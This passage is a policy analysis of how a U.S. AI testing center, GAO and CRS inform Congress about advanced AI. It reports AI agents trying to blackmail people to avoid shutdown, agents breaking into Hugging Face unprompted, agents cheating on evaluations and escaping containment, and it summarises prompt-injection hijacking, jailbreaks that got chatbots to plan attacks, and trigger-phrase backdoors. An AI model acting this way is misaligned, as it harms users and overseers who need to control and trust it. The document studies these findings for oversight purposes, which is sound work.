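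The Commerce Department founded the U.S. AI Safety Institute in late 2023, shortly after President Biden's executive order on AI. The institute and its British counterpart tested some new models together before companies released them. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025).

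MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, called this a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, which is partly right. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the center still had to look for AI abilities that might threaten national security, such as those useful for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. But its new mandate also covered the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. The center's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and mentions covert malicious behavior only in connection with adversaries' systems, and the mandate does not explicitly cover an American model that escapes its developers'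 control.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to study leading Chinese models. Two months earlier, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China, had urged the Commerce Department to focus the institute on China's AI, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025). The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, has arranged for CAISI to help evaluate AI before the government adopts it.

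American developers submit their models under voluntary agreements. The center can test open-weight models without an agreement because it can download them.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Some were public, and CAISI built other, private ones with universities and federal agencies. Keeping a benchmark private makes it harder for developers to train a model on the questions, but also harder for outsiders to check the results.

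The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model matched V3.1's performance at a 35% lower average cost.

Two of the tests dealt with security. In the hijacking test, AI agents working on a user's task came across malicious instructions designed to divert them. An attacker might hide such instructions in an email the agent has to read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

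The other test measured how often models complied with openly malicious requests. CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The compliance result is easier to interpret because NIST gave both rates. Its announcement doesn't state the number of requests, but even with only 100, chance would typically shift each rate by about five percentage points at most, which couldn't explain an 86-point gap. For hijacking, the announcement gives only a ratio. "12 times" could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%, a difference that would matter to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email.

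The comparison also combines open and closed models. A business that wants to run a model on its own computers can't choose GPT-5 or Opus 4, so its alternative in this group was gpt-oss. The announcement gives no separate security figures for gpt-oss.

### Later evaluations

CAISI then tested a series of Chinese open-weight models soon after their release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* described that model, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, as the most capable from China at the time. In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

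The eight-month figure comes from a single score that combines many tests. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), NIST (2026) explained that a gain of 400 points on its scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. The score is useful for tracking general progress, but a model that is eight months behind overall may lag by much less in one dangerous skill.

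GLM-5.2 had mixed results on safety. It would help agents develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models. But NIST's full assessment found it potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June. In July the center and the UK AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better. They used ExploitBench, which sets milestones for turning a software flaw into a usable attack and counts the tasks in which a model reaches each one. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to NIST. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and the center has published an assessment of it too.

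### What tests can and can't tell legislators

A test measures how often a model behaves in a given way under stated conditions, which neither Gladstone's interviews nor an expert panel could do. A lab employee can warn that a model's safeguards are weak, but a legislator can't learn from that warning how often they fail or whether a competitor's are better. Anyone with suitable computers can also download R1-0528 and run the public benchmarks to check the results.

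The rate applies only to those conditions. Hijacked agents in a simulation don't face the filters and human checks that a careful company would add, and a real attacker may know a more effective method than the tester. NIST also acknowledges that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. The gap between 94% and 8% therefore matters a great deal to a business whose customers might misuse its chatbot, but less to a skilled attacker, who can remove the safeguards from an open American model as well.

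Tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. Testers may not find the best way to use a model, so a low score doesn't prove that it lacks a skill. An agent can also get a high score by cheating, as OpenAI's agents tried to do when they broke into Hugging Face. CAISI has published a research post about cheating on agent evaluations.

A test also cannot measure how likely real misuse is. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to help them commit a serious crime, using the same jailbreak as CAISI. At the measured rates, about 940 would get a response if they used R1-0528, and about 80 if they used an American model. If one in 10,000 of those responses led to a crime that would not otherwise have happened, the expected number of extra crimes would be about 0.09 for R1-0528 and 0.008 for the American model. Only the 94% and 8% response rates come from the test. The 1,000 people and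 the one-in-10,000 rate are invented, and nobody has good figures for either. Criminals can also choose the most permissive model they can find, in which case refusals by other models do little to prevent misuse.

A better measure of danger is uplift, the difference between what people can do with a model and without it. The 2025 trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work measured uplift. On November 24, 2026, the center asked for public comments on draft guidance for such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies take longer than automated tests because they need human volunteers, and a new model may come out before the results do.

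### The center's role after the 2026 orders

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave the most sensitive testing to agencies other than NIST. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency design the process, and they must consult NIST and other bodies. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", to which the order's voluntary testing applies.

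A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center keep publishing where possible. Budd (2026) argued that the center's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so any pause was either short or incomplete.

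Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances check the evaluations. That would be a sensible compromise, since these centers could see the secret tests and don't depend on AI companies for money.

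Collin Burns lost his job as the center's director after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. That autumn the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) covers the change at NASA. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

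### Did the tests serve policy aims?

Critics' best evidence is Lutnick's announcement of the DeepSeek results, in which he declared that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The center's mandate includes ensuring American dominance of international standards, an awkward duty for a body that evaluates foreign competitors. NIST's list of the center's publications since the renaming names only Chinese models, although the evaluations include American models for comparison.

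This criticism has good replies. Leaders of both parties on the House committee had asked for work on China, and a government can reasonably want to know what its main rival has built. Open weights make the Chinese models easy to test without a confidentiality agreement and let others check the results. The center also published findings favorable to Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2's relatively good resistance to hijacking. The focus on Chinese models doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it leaves Congress with much less public information about the American models that most Americans use.

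The 2025 evaluation had found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. In August 2026 Ro Khanna of California, by then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick to complain that the center had reportedly stopped publishing such findings, although the Action Plan had specifically asked for them (Khanna 2026). If the center drops a measure after a year, legislators can't tell whether the problem is getting better or worse.

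### How the results reached Congress

The evaluations reach legislators mainly because NIST posts them online. Budd cited two of the DeepSeek evaluations in his letter, and Khanna cited the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Think tanks also pass the results on, often with policy advice. In August, CNAS (2026) used five CAISI reports to argue that the United States should "go on offense" against China's AI developers. The tests support the claim that the models have weak safeguards, but they don't show that this remedy would work.

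On November 20, 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In its announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get those companies "addicted".

Most of the two committees' evidence came from sources other than model tests. Over seven months they obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also drew on classified briefings, closed meetings with specialists and a joint advisory from three security agencies, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told the committees Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day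 with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash estimated replacing one such model could take six months.

The chairmen based part of their warning about hacking on government testing. Their foreword cited NIST's finding that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks so far. They almost certainly meant GLM-5.3, because Kimi K3 had already beaten GLM-5.2. They also cited an American developer's report that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity.

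NIST's ranking shows only that the model beat other open models. The comparison with Mythos came from a company that competes with Zhipu, and a five-month lag is hardly different from a six-month one. The chairmen's point about the danger itself was better supported, since people can download this model and remove its safeguards. In a June report, CNAS (2026) had likewise advised judging Chinese systems by their capabilities as well as by how far behind they are.

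The chairmen concluded that businesses choose Chinese models largely because of cost, and that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. This fits less well with CAISI's 2025 evaluation, which found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best. Both findings can be true, because CAISI's cheaper model may not have been one that companies could download and adapt, and a year had passed between the two.

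They also warned that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations can't detect. For example, a model could write safe code until a particular phrase appears in a request. This limit of testing applies to American models too, and it means that no Chinese developer could clear its model by passing the usual tests. Before using the warning as grounds for a ban, Congress would need to decide what further evidence it would accept.

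## What the Government Accountability Office tells Congress about advanced AI

The Commerce Department's testing center gives Congress little public information about American models. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested four of them and got each one to help plan an attack in the United States. GAO mostly does more routine work on AI, checking how federal agencies use it and explaining the technology to legislators.

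### How GAO carries out a study

GAO gets more requests than it can handle, so it puts studies required by law first, then requests from committee leaders, then requests from other members. Unlike the Congressional Research Service, which works mainly from existing sources, GAO often collects its own evidence.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs and recommends improvements. It also publishes technology assessments, which are long studies of a new technology, and "spotlights", which are two-page introductions that take about three months to produce, according to GAO (2025).

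GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) is a typical technology assessment. The staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. In many assessments, outside specialists also comment on a draft. The report lists 16 policy options under four goals, including requiring a person's approval before an AI system takes an important cybersecurity action and keeping unpredictable AI out of important functions until someone certifies it.

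The options GAO offers to legislators, agencies, companies and standards bodies are weaker than its recommendations, because an agency must respond to a recommendation but nobody has to respond to an option. In an April 2025 assessment of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), GAO included keeping the status quo among the options. Offering options helps GAO stay out of political fights, but it leaves legislators to choose among many of them.

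Another support agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), used to assess technology for Congress, which created it in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended its funding. GAO began doing technology assessments on a trial basis in 2002, at Congress's request, and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Like GAO in its technology assessments, OTA preferred options to recommendations, but it did not conduct audits.

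### Audits of federal programs

GAO published an accountability framework for AI in June 2021. It sets out practices for governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions for auditors to ask about each. An auditor might ask whether an agency still checks a system's accuracy after putting it into use. The framework helps people manage a particular system, but it wasn't meant for deciding whether to build a more powerful one.

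In December 2023 GAO reported that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had about 1,200 current or planned uses for AI, about 200 of them already in operation. Fifteen of the 20 had submitted incomplete or inaccurate lists of their AI uses, and two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. Such audits matter for safety because an agency can't turn off a faulty system it doesn't know it has.

Agencies were slow to carry out that audit's recommendations, and one that GAO counted as done looks doubtful. GAO had asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to publish a schedule for its guidance on AI. GAO marked this as done in July 2024 because President Biden's executive order on AI listed tasks and deadlines. President Trump revoked the order six months later.

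GAO reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents for its September 2025 survey of federal AI requirements. It found 94 current requirements that affected the whole government, and ten executive-branch groups that oversee or advise on AI. Because the survey covered only current requirements, it left out the studies of AI and weapons that Biden's order had required. GAO did not set out to judge whether the requirements were enough to protect the public.

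Two 2026 audits found more basic problems. Officials at four agencies, including the Defense and Homeland Security departments, told GAO they were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI because their policies did not require them to collect any. GAO also found that OMB's guidance did not adequately address eight of ten privacy problems, according to *The U.S. Government Isn’t Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a post by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group.

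### Explaining generative AI and competitiveness

Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey, both Democrats, requested GAO's October 2024 report on how companies train and release generative AI. GAO read company documents and interviewed representatives of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies said they test their models, monitor how customers use them and hire specialists to look for weaknesses, but GAO did not evaluate how well these practices worked.

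GAO reported that test questions can leak into a model's training data, which makes the scores unreliable, and that attackers may need no programming skill to get around a model's safeguards. The companies also kept details of their training data secret, so GAO couldn't evaluate whether they were following their own policies on it.

Unlike Gladstone's anonymous sources, GAO's interviewees spoke for their companies and had a reason to make the safeguards sound good. GAO also attributed some of its criticisms only to "an expert," so readers can't trace all of its claims either.

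Catastrophic risk takes up very little of the 13-page report. In one sentence, GAO noted that several developers test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking ability and "autonomous replication", in which a model copies itself without human help. It did not report what the tests had found or explain why a company would worry about replication.

The April 2025 assessment covered generative AI's effects on people and the environment. GAO listed five risks to people, including unsafe systems that give false information or enable malicious behavior. It wrote that definitive statements were difficult because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose some important details. A July 2025 report in the same series covered federal agencies' use of generative AI, which GAO found had grown about ninefold in a year.

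In May 2026 GAO published a framework for judging how competitive the United States is in AI. To use it, an analyst chooses an outcome, such as influence over global technical standards, then picks measures of it, analyzes the data and develops policy options. The framework groups the factors that affect competitiveness into science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. According to Legis1, the report is 82 pages long and makes no recommendations to agencies.

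The framework could have improved the USCC's argument for an AGI program because it would have made the commissioners define what they wanted to win and how they would measure it. However, the only risks GAO named in its summary were lost jobs and higher energy use. An analyst could use the framework to rank a country highly for building AI systems quickly without asking whether the country could control them.

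### Loss of control

GAO's clearest statement on loss of control is one sentence in *AI Agents*, a two-page spotlight published in September 2025. It reports that in one test, AI agents "tried to blackmail humans to avoid being shut down". GAO also said that mistakes could go undetected without enough oversight, and that many existing tests were unsuitable for agents because they ignored how agents interact with other systems.

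GAO didn't identify the test behind its sentence about blackmail or mention how often the agents behaved this way. It was probably referring to experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, in which researchers deliberately put models in a situation where blackmail might help them. The spotlight's only outside reference, a paper from October 2024, is too old to be the source. Without this context, a legislator might mistake the result for normal behavior or dismiss it as a rumor.

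Ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the same spotlight described existing agents as limited to specific purposes. It cited a study in which the best agent completed about 30% of software tasks on its own.

GAO's November 2026 cybersecurity study covers more advanced agents, including some that carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. But its first question was how AI has helped "threat actors", and both incidents in its summary involved human attackers. Like the NSCAI's definition of a threat, this focus makes it easy to overlook an agent that attacks someone without orders. Some of the study's policy options, such as requiring human approval for important actions, would still help against such an agent.

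### The covert test

GAO has been much more direct about misuse. *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), another GAO spotlight, warned that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. It also said that developers' incentives favored better performance over security, which was one of Gladstone's main complaints about the labs.

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to investigate how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. Its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the four produced information for bombings meant to cause mass casualties and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

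The safeguards reacted in every case by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. A suspended account gives the company a chance to notice an attacker, which makes the result less alarming, but it is still worrying that the investigators did not need a new or secret method.

GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but thought the chatbots saved time by assembling a plan in hours instead of weeks or months. Its summary doesn't describe a comparison group that planned the same attacks without AI, so GAO judged the time saved rather than measuring it. The test showed that a persistent investigator could get past the safeguards, which matters if even one equally persistent person wants to kill people, but it didn't measure how often the safeguards fail.

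GAO wrote in its 61-page report that AI's "misuse represents a growing risk to national and economic security" (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). This is the report's strongest statement about misuse. But a bombing that killed hundreds of people would be a terrible crime without being a global catastrophe, and GAO's test did not involve biological weapons.

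| GAO report | Space given to misuse | Space given to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Training and deployment, October 2024 | A full section on jailbreaks and other ways to make models produce harmful output, and part of one sentence on developers' tests | The words "autonomous replication" in the same sentence |
| AI agents, September 2025 | One short paragraph | One short paragraph, including the sentence on blackmail |
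| Malicious use, December 2025 | The whole spotlight | None |
| Competitiveness, May 2026 | None in the summary | None in the summary |
| Covert testing, November 2026 | The whole study | Outside the study's question |
| Cybersecurity, November 2026 | A main subject, limited to cyberattacks | Some options for limiting what AI can do without approval |

### The proposal for a study of catastrophic risk

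In October 2022, the month the State Department advertised the contract that Gladstone won, a think tank proposed a similar study by GAO. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* (2022) called on Congress to order a technology assessment of catastrophic risks from AI, covering misinformation, cyberattacks, dangers to critical infrastructure, and AGI.

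The foundation thought GAO's view of AI was out of date. In a 2019 article, GAO had considered AI with broad reasoning abilities highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. The foundation cited two later forecasts, one giving a 50% chance of "transformative" AI by 2055 and the other a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. It argued that because these forecasts are uncertain, there might be only a decade or two to prepare. A study could help Congress decide what safety research to fund and which laws to pass.

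GAO would have been a good choice because it sold no training courses and had not campaigned on the subject. But the foundation's suggested reading list came from "the AI safety and forecasting community", including research centers at Oxford and Cambridge that specialized in such risks. GAO would have needed to add skeptics to avoid the problem Gladstone had with its interviews.

Congress does not appear to have requested this study. The closest requests are Hassan's and a March 2026 letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee asked how AI had changed what violent extremists can do and the work of the agencies that try to stop them, and how those agencies cooperate with technology companies. Both requests concern attacks by people, and neither covers AGI or a system that escapes its developers' control.

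### Caution and foresight

GAO has good reasons to be careful. Hassan, a Democrat, and the Republican-controlled House committee both went to GAO because they could expect members of the other party to take its findings seriously. GAO would lose some of that trust if it predicted a catastrophe and couldn't support the prediction. It also normally requires someone who did not work on a report to check the facts against the evidence. This lets the agency trace its claims to evidence even when the public can't, an assurance Gladstone's readers did not have.

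But GAO's careful work on existing programs can leave Congress unprepared for new dangers. A legislator who relied on its spotlight on agents, for example, would have been surprised by what agents did the next summer. GAO's audits are also of limited use here because most of the dangerous systems belong to private companies rather than the agencies it audits.

GAO does look ahead on other subjects. It regularly projects the federal debt decades ahead, and in November 2024 it began a series on technologies that could have large long-term effects. The debt projections start from existing tax and spending laws, but AI forecasts have no comparable starting point, so GAO would face the same difficulty that led RAND not to give a probability.

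However, GAO could do a useful study without giving a probability. It could report what different groups of experts expect, how many hold each view, and what evidence would change their minds. It could then check whether any federal agency is looking for that evidence and has a plan in case it appears. That step would be an ordinary audit, so GAO's caution is not a good reason to avoid the subject.

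Getting information from the labs would be harder. GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records but no general right to those of private companies. If developers would not share details of their training data in 2024, they would probably be even more reluctant to share records of how their agents escaped containment. Congress could require developers to share those records, or GAO could use the records of agencies that test models.

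Congress shares responsibility for the gap because GAO mostly answers the questions legislators ask, and they have asked about training data, competitiveness and terrorism. The head of GAO did start a study without a request, but it covered the government's AI requirements.

### Use in hearings and bills

GAO's work on AI reaches Congress mainly through its oversight of agencies. In September 2025, for example, GAO used its accountability practices when it testified to a House subcommittee about AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

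GAO's next studies may have more influence on legislation. In February 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) asked GAO to review AI laws and regulations. The committee cited the House AI task force, which had recommended a study of federal and state rules, so the task force's influence is documented. The review could help Congress decide which state laws to override. It is harder to find a bill on frontier AI that clearly began with a GAO report.

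The covert test has had the quickest effect. On the day GAO released the results, Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, announced that one of her first hearings would be about AI risks and ways to improve safety. She said that without action by Congress, a major attack planned with AI was a matter of "when — not if". GAO's evidence doesn't support that much certainty, because an attacker with a good plan still has to obtain materials and avoid arrest. But senators can use it to ask the companies whether the techniques that worked in the spring still work.

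## What the Congressional Research Service tells Congress about advanced AI

An aide preparing for Hassan's hearings on AI risk can phone an analyst at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), ask for a briefing, or request a memo written only for that office. CRS keeps these memos confidential unless the member who requested them releases them. It also writes general reports for every office in Congress, and since 2018 it has had to post them online.

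The public reports often include leaving the law as it is among the options. CRS doesn't recommend any of the options, so a Republican who wants to override state AI laws and a Democrat who wants to license AI developers can use the same report. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, found through interviews and a survey that CRS staff had a reputation for compiling research quickly and well. However, compiling existing research can't fill gaps in what researchers know.

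### The subjects CRS covers

In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed 46 products that focus on AI, including a few videos and an infographic. Its November update of the list has 75.

| Category | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overview and regulation | 6 | 13 |
| Generative AI | 7 | 7 |
| Biological sciences | 3 | 5 |
| Defense and national security | 7 | 12 |
| Economics and labor | 3 | 7 |
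| Elections | 2 | 2 |
| Facial recognition and biometrics | 3 | 4 |
| Finance | 4 | 5 |
| Health care | 4 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 10 |
| Patents and other intellectual property | 2 | 3 |
| Right of publicity (control over commercial use of one's name or face) | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 75 |

No title on either list contains the terms "AGI", "superintelligence" or "frontier AI". In April, the title closest to Gladstone's concerns was about AI agents and cyberattacks. Five other products covered copyright, patents or the right of publicity, and two covered AI's effects on jobs. Judging by the titles, no product was mainly about how the government buys AI. Three of the seven defense products were about autonomous weapons, which can be dangerous without being especially advanced.

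By November, CRS had added a video on AI agents and cyberattacks and reports on President Trump's June order about advanced AI, on biosecurity, and on whether antitrust law lets AI companies cooperate on safety. The number of CRS products with "data centers" in the title rose from three to eight over the same period.

Counting titles is a crude measure, because a two-page brief counts as much as a long report and some products discuss frontier models without naming them in the title. The list also leaves out the confidential memos. But the list does show which subjects CRS thought deserved a separate public explanation, and AGI was not one of them.

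Congress shares the responsibility, because CRS works at its direction. CRS also has few specialists. One analyst wrote or co-wrote nine of the 13 products in the first two categories of the April list, and another wrote or co-wrote all seven on defense.

### How CRS describes disputed dangers

The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) came out ten days after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement warning of extinction from AI. The paper covered false information, bias and jobs, but not catastrophic risk. That August the service published a longer overview whose section on risks dealt with bias, false content, lost jobs and the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their answers.

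Two years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the arguments of supporters of broad federal rules and of critics who feared that such rules would stifle innovation. "Other analysts" rejected this as a false choice and preferred targeted rules. The word "existential" appears only in a quotation from a Stanford University report, which argued that governments can't wait for perfect information before they act.

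CRS stated as fact, rather than as one side's opinion, that aligning AI systems with human goals remains a technical challenge. This is one of the main premises of the Gladstone plan. But CRS gave it only one sentence, citing a World Economic Forum article, and did not explain what a powerful system with the wrong goals might do.

Phrases such as "some experts" are a weakness of this style. CRS wrote that "some experts" had warned of a race to the bottom in which AI becomes unsafe because companies develop it too fast. The footnote cites one news item, about Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A legislator would probably give the warning more weight if they knew it came from the head of a leading lab, and might also want to know whether other lab heads agreed.

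CRS handled licensing in a similar way. It attributed the idea of a licensing agency to Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, then reported the concern that licensing would keep start-ups and open-source developers out of the market. That concern is reasonable, but CRS did not mention that people outside the industry had also proposed licensing, so a reader could easily take the proposal for a scheme by large companies to protect themselves.

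The biosecurity report shows that presenting both sides can obscure the weight of the evidence. The Congressional Research Service wrote that some researchers and companies think people could misuse AI to make dangerous biological agents, while others have "downplayed" what AI can do in biology. It added that AI-generated designs might not work. By the time of the November 2026 update, researchers had made working viruses from AI designs, and the trial with novices had found no clear benefit from chatbots in the laboratory. The report includes neither result, although together they would have been much more informative to a legislator than the two opinions.

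CRS's rule against recommending policies doesn't prevent it from judging evidence, and it can be more definite when it has data. In an August 2026 report on AI investment, it wrote that as of July there was "no evidence of widespread labor market disruptions" caused by AI.

### Agents and frontier models

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) first published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* on January 14, 2026, four months after Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its Claude models. Anthropic attributed the campaign to hackers backed by the Chinese government. CRS updated the report on February 3 and wrote that the hackers were "allegedly" able to automate 80% to 90% of the campaign, which targeted about 30 organizations.

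CRS called the campaign the first documented cyberattack orchestrated by AI, and added that some researchers doubted it was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic had claimed. The warning was fair, since Anthropic was describing its own product, but CRS did not name the researchers or explain their reasons, so readers could not judge who was right.

CRS also wrote that the hackers had targeted "the code behind" Claude. It had apparently misunderstood Anthropic's report that the hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack other organizations. The mistake matters because preventing the theft of an AI model requires different defenses than preventing its use in attacks.

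The report defines AGI in a single bracketed sentence as a theoretical AI "capable of human-level cognition". This definition is easy to understand, but it leaves unclear whether AGI would have to match people at every task or only at most of them, and Congress's own advisers have disagreed on this point.

CRS ended the report with questions for legislators instead of advice. One was whether companies should have to let the government test their models before release, among the most important choices Congress faces on frontier AI. But CRS assumed a human adversary in all its questions about attacks. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. CRS updated the report again that July, and Legis1 describes its warning as being about state-sponsored hackers and criminals.

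The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more analytical. It identifies three ways the voluntary testing that President Trump ordered in June could miss a dangerous model: major developers might decline to take part, the government might define the covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems would give attackers a new target. A congressional office could ask about any of these points at a hearing without accepting a particular policy.

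CRS also noticed a change in what the government meant by a safe model. The Biden administration had emphasized safety, including alignment with human values, but the Trump administration appeared to be shifting the emphasis to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. Such security does little to prevent loss of control.

However, CRS published this report on July 9, a week after five of the order's deadlines, and did not say whether agencies had met them. Finding out would have required the kind of checking that GAO does.

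### The Anthropic dispute

CRS keeps its reports current by revising them, as it did with its report on the government's dispute with Anthropic. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defense secretary moved to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic had refused to allow the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. By mid-April CRS had a short paper on the weapons question. Its report *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) followed on May 5, and MeriTalk reported on an update of July 31. CRS updated the report again on October 14, less than three weeks after an appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's two supply-chain designations.

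This report helps readers test Anthropic's disputed claim that the government was doing it irreparable harm. CRS reported that the company's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million and that its sales in May were running at more than $47 billion a year. The contract came to less than half a percent of a year's sales. CRS also explained that the larger danger to Anthropic was that other customers and investors might leave.

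The report was weaker on model safety. CRS cited a December 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that safeguards were improving but that every system it tested had vulnerabilities. The October update didn't mention the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic had disclosed, or the institute's own incident with Mythos 5. The report was mainly about competition and the government's legal powers, but Congress can't judge a dispute over how far to trust a company's models without knowing how those models have behaved.

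The biosecurity report uses the term "loss of control" only when describing policies published by OpenAI and Anthropic. CRS does not explain the term, how an AI system might escape its developers, or how likely experts think this is.

### Whether CRS uses the other government studies

None of the 170 footnotes in the 2025 report on regulation cites Gladstone. One mentions the NSCAI, because a law required the White House budget office to consider the commission's advice on responsible AI. The USCC appears only as the publisher of Ngor Luong's testimony about China. CRS did not discuss the USCC's proposal for an AGI program, which the congressionally funded commission had made less than seven months earlier. The 2026 reports on agents, the June order, Anthropic and biosecurity don't discuss any of the three studies in their text.

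CRS wrote a separate paper on the biotechnology commission's final report and the options it gave Congress. CRS could have done the same for the Gladstone plan, explaining what was known about the interviews and which proposals would need a new law.

CRS may have considered the Gladstone plan too speculative or too hard to verify, and there is a case for keeping anonymous interviews out of a reference work. But CRS has cited speculative work elsewhere. In a passage on what could happen if AI replaced large numbers of workers, its August report on AI investment links to a scenario of an economic crisis in 2028 by the investment newsletter Citrini Research. CRS told readers that the idea was theoretical and that the evidence did not yet show such disruption. It could write about loss of control in the same way.

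### Government stakes in AI companies

That report, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), shows how fast CRS can respond to a new question. In June the press reported that President Trump was interested in the government owning part of some AI companies. A Senate bill would make certain companies hand over half their equity to a public fund, which would pay the public and give the government votes and board seats. CRS published a two-page explanation by August 28, eleven weeks after one of the news stories it cited, while GAO needs about three months to produce a two-page spotlight.

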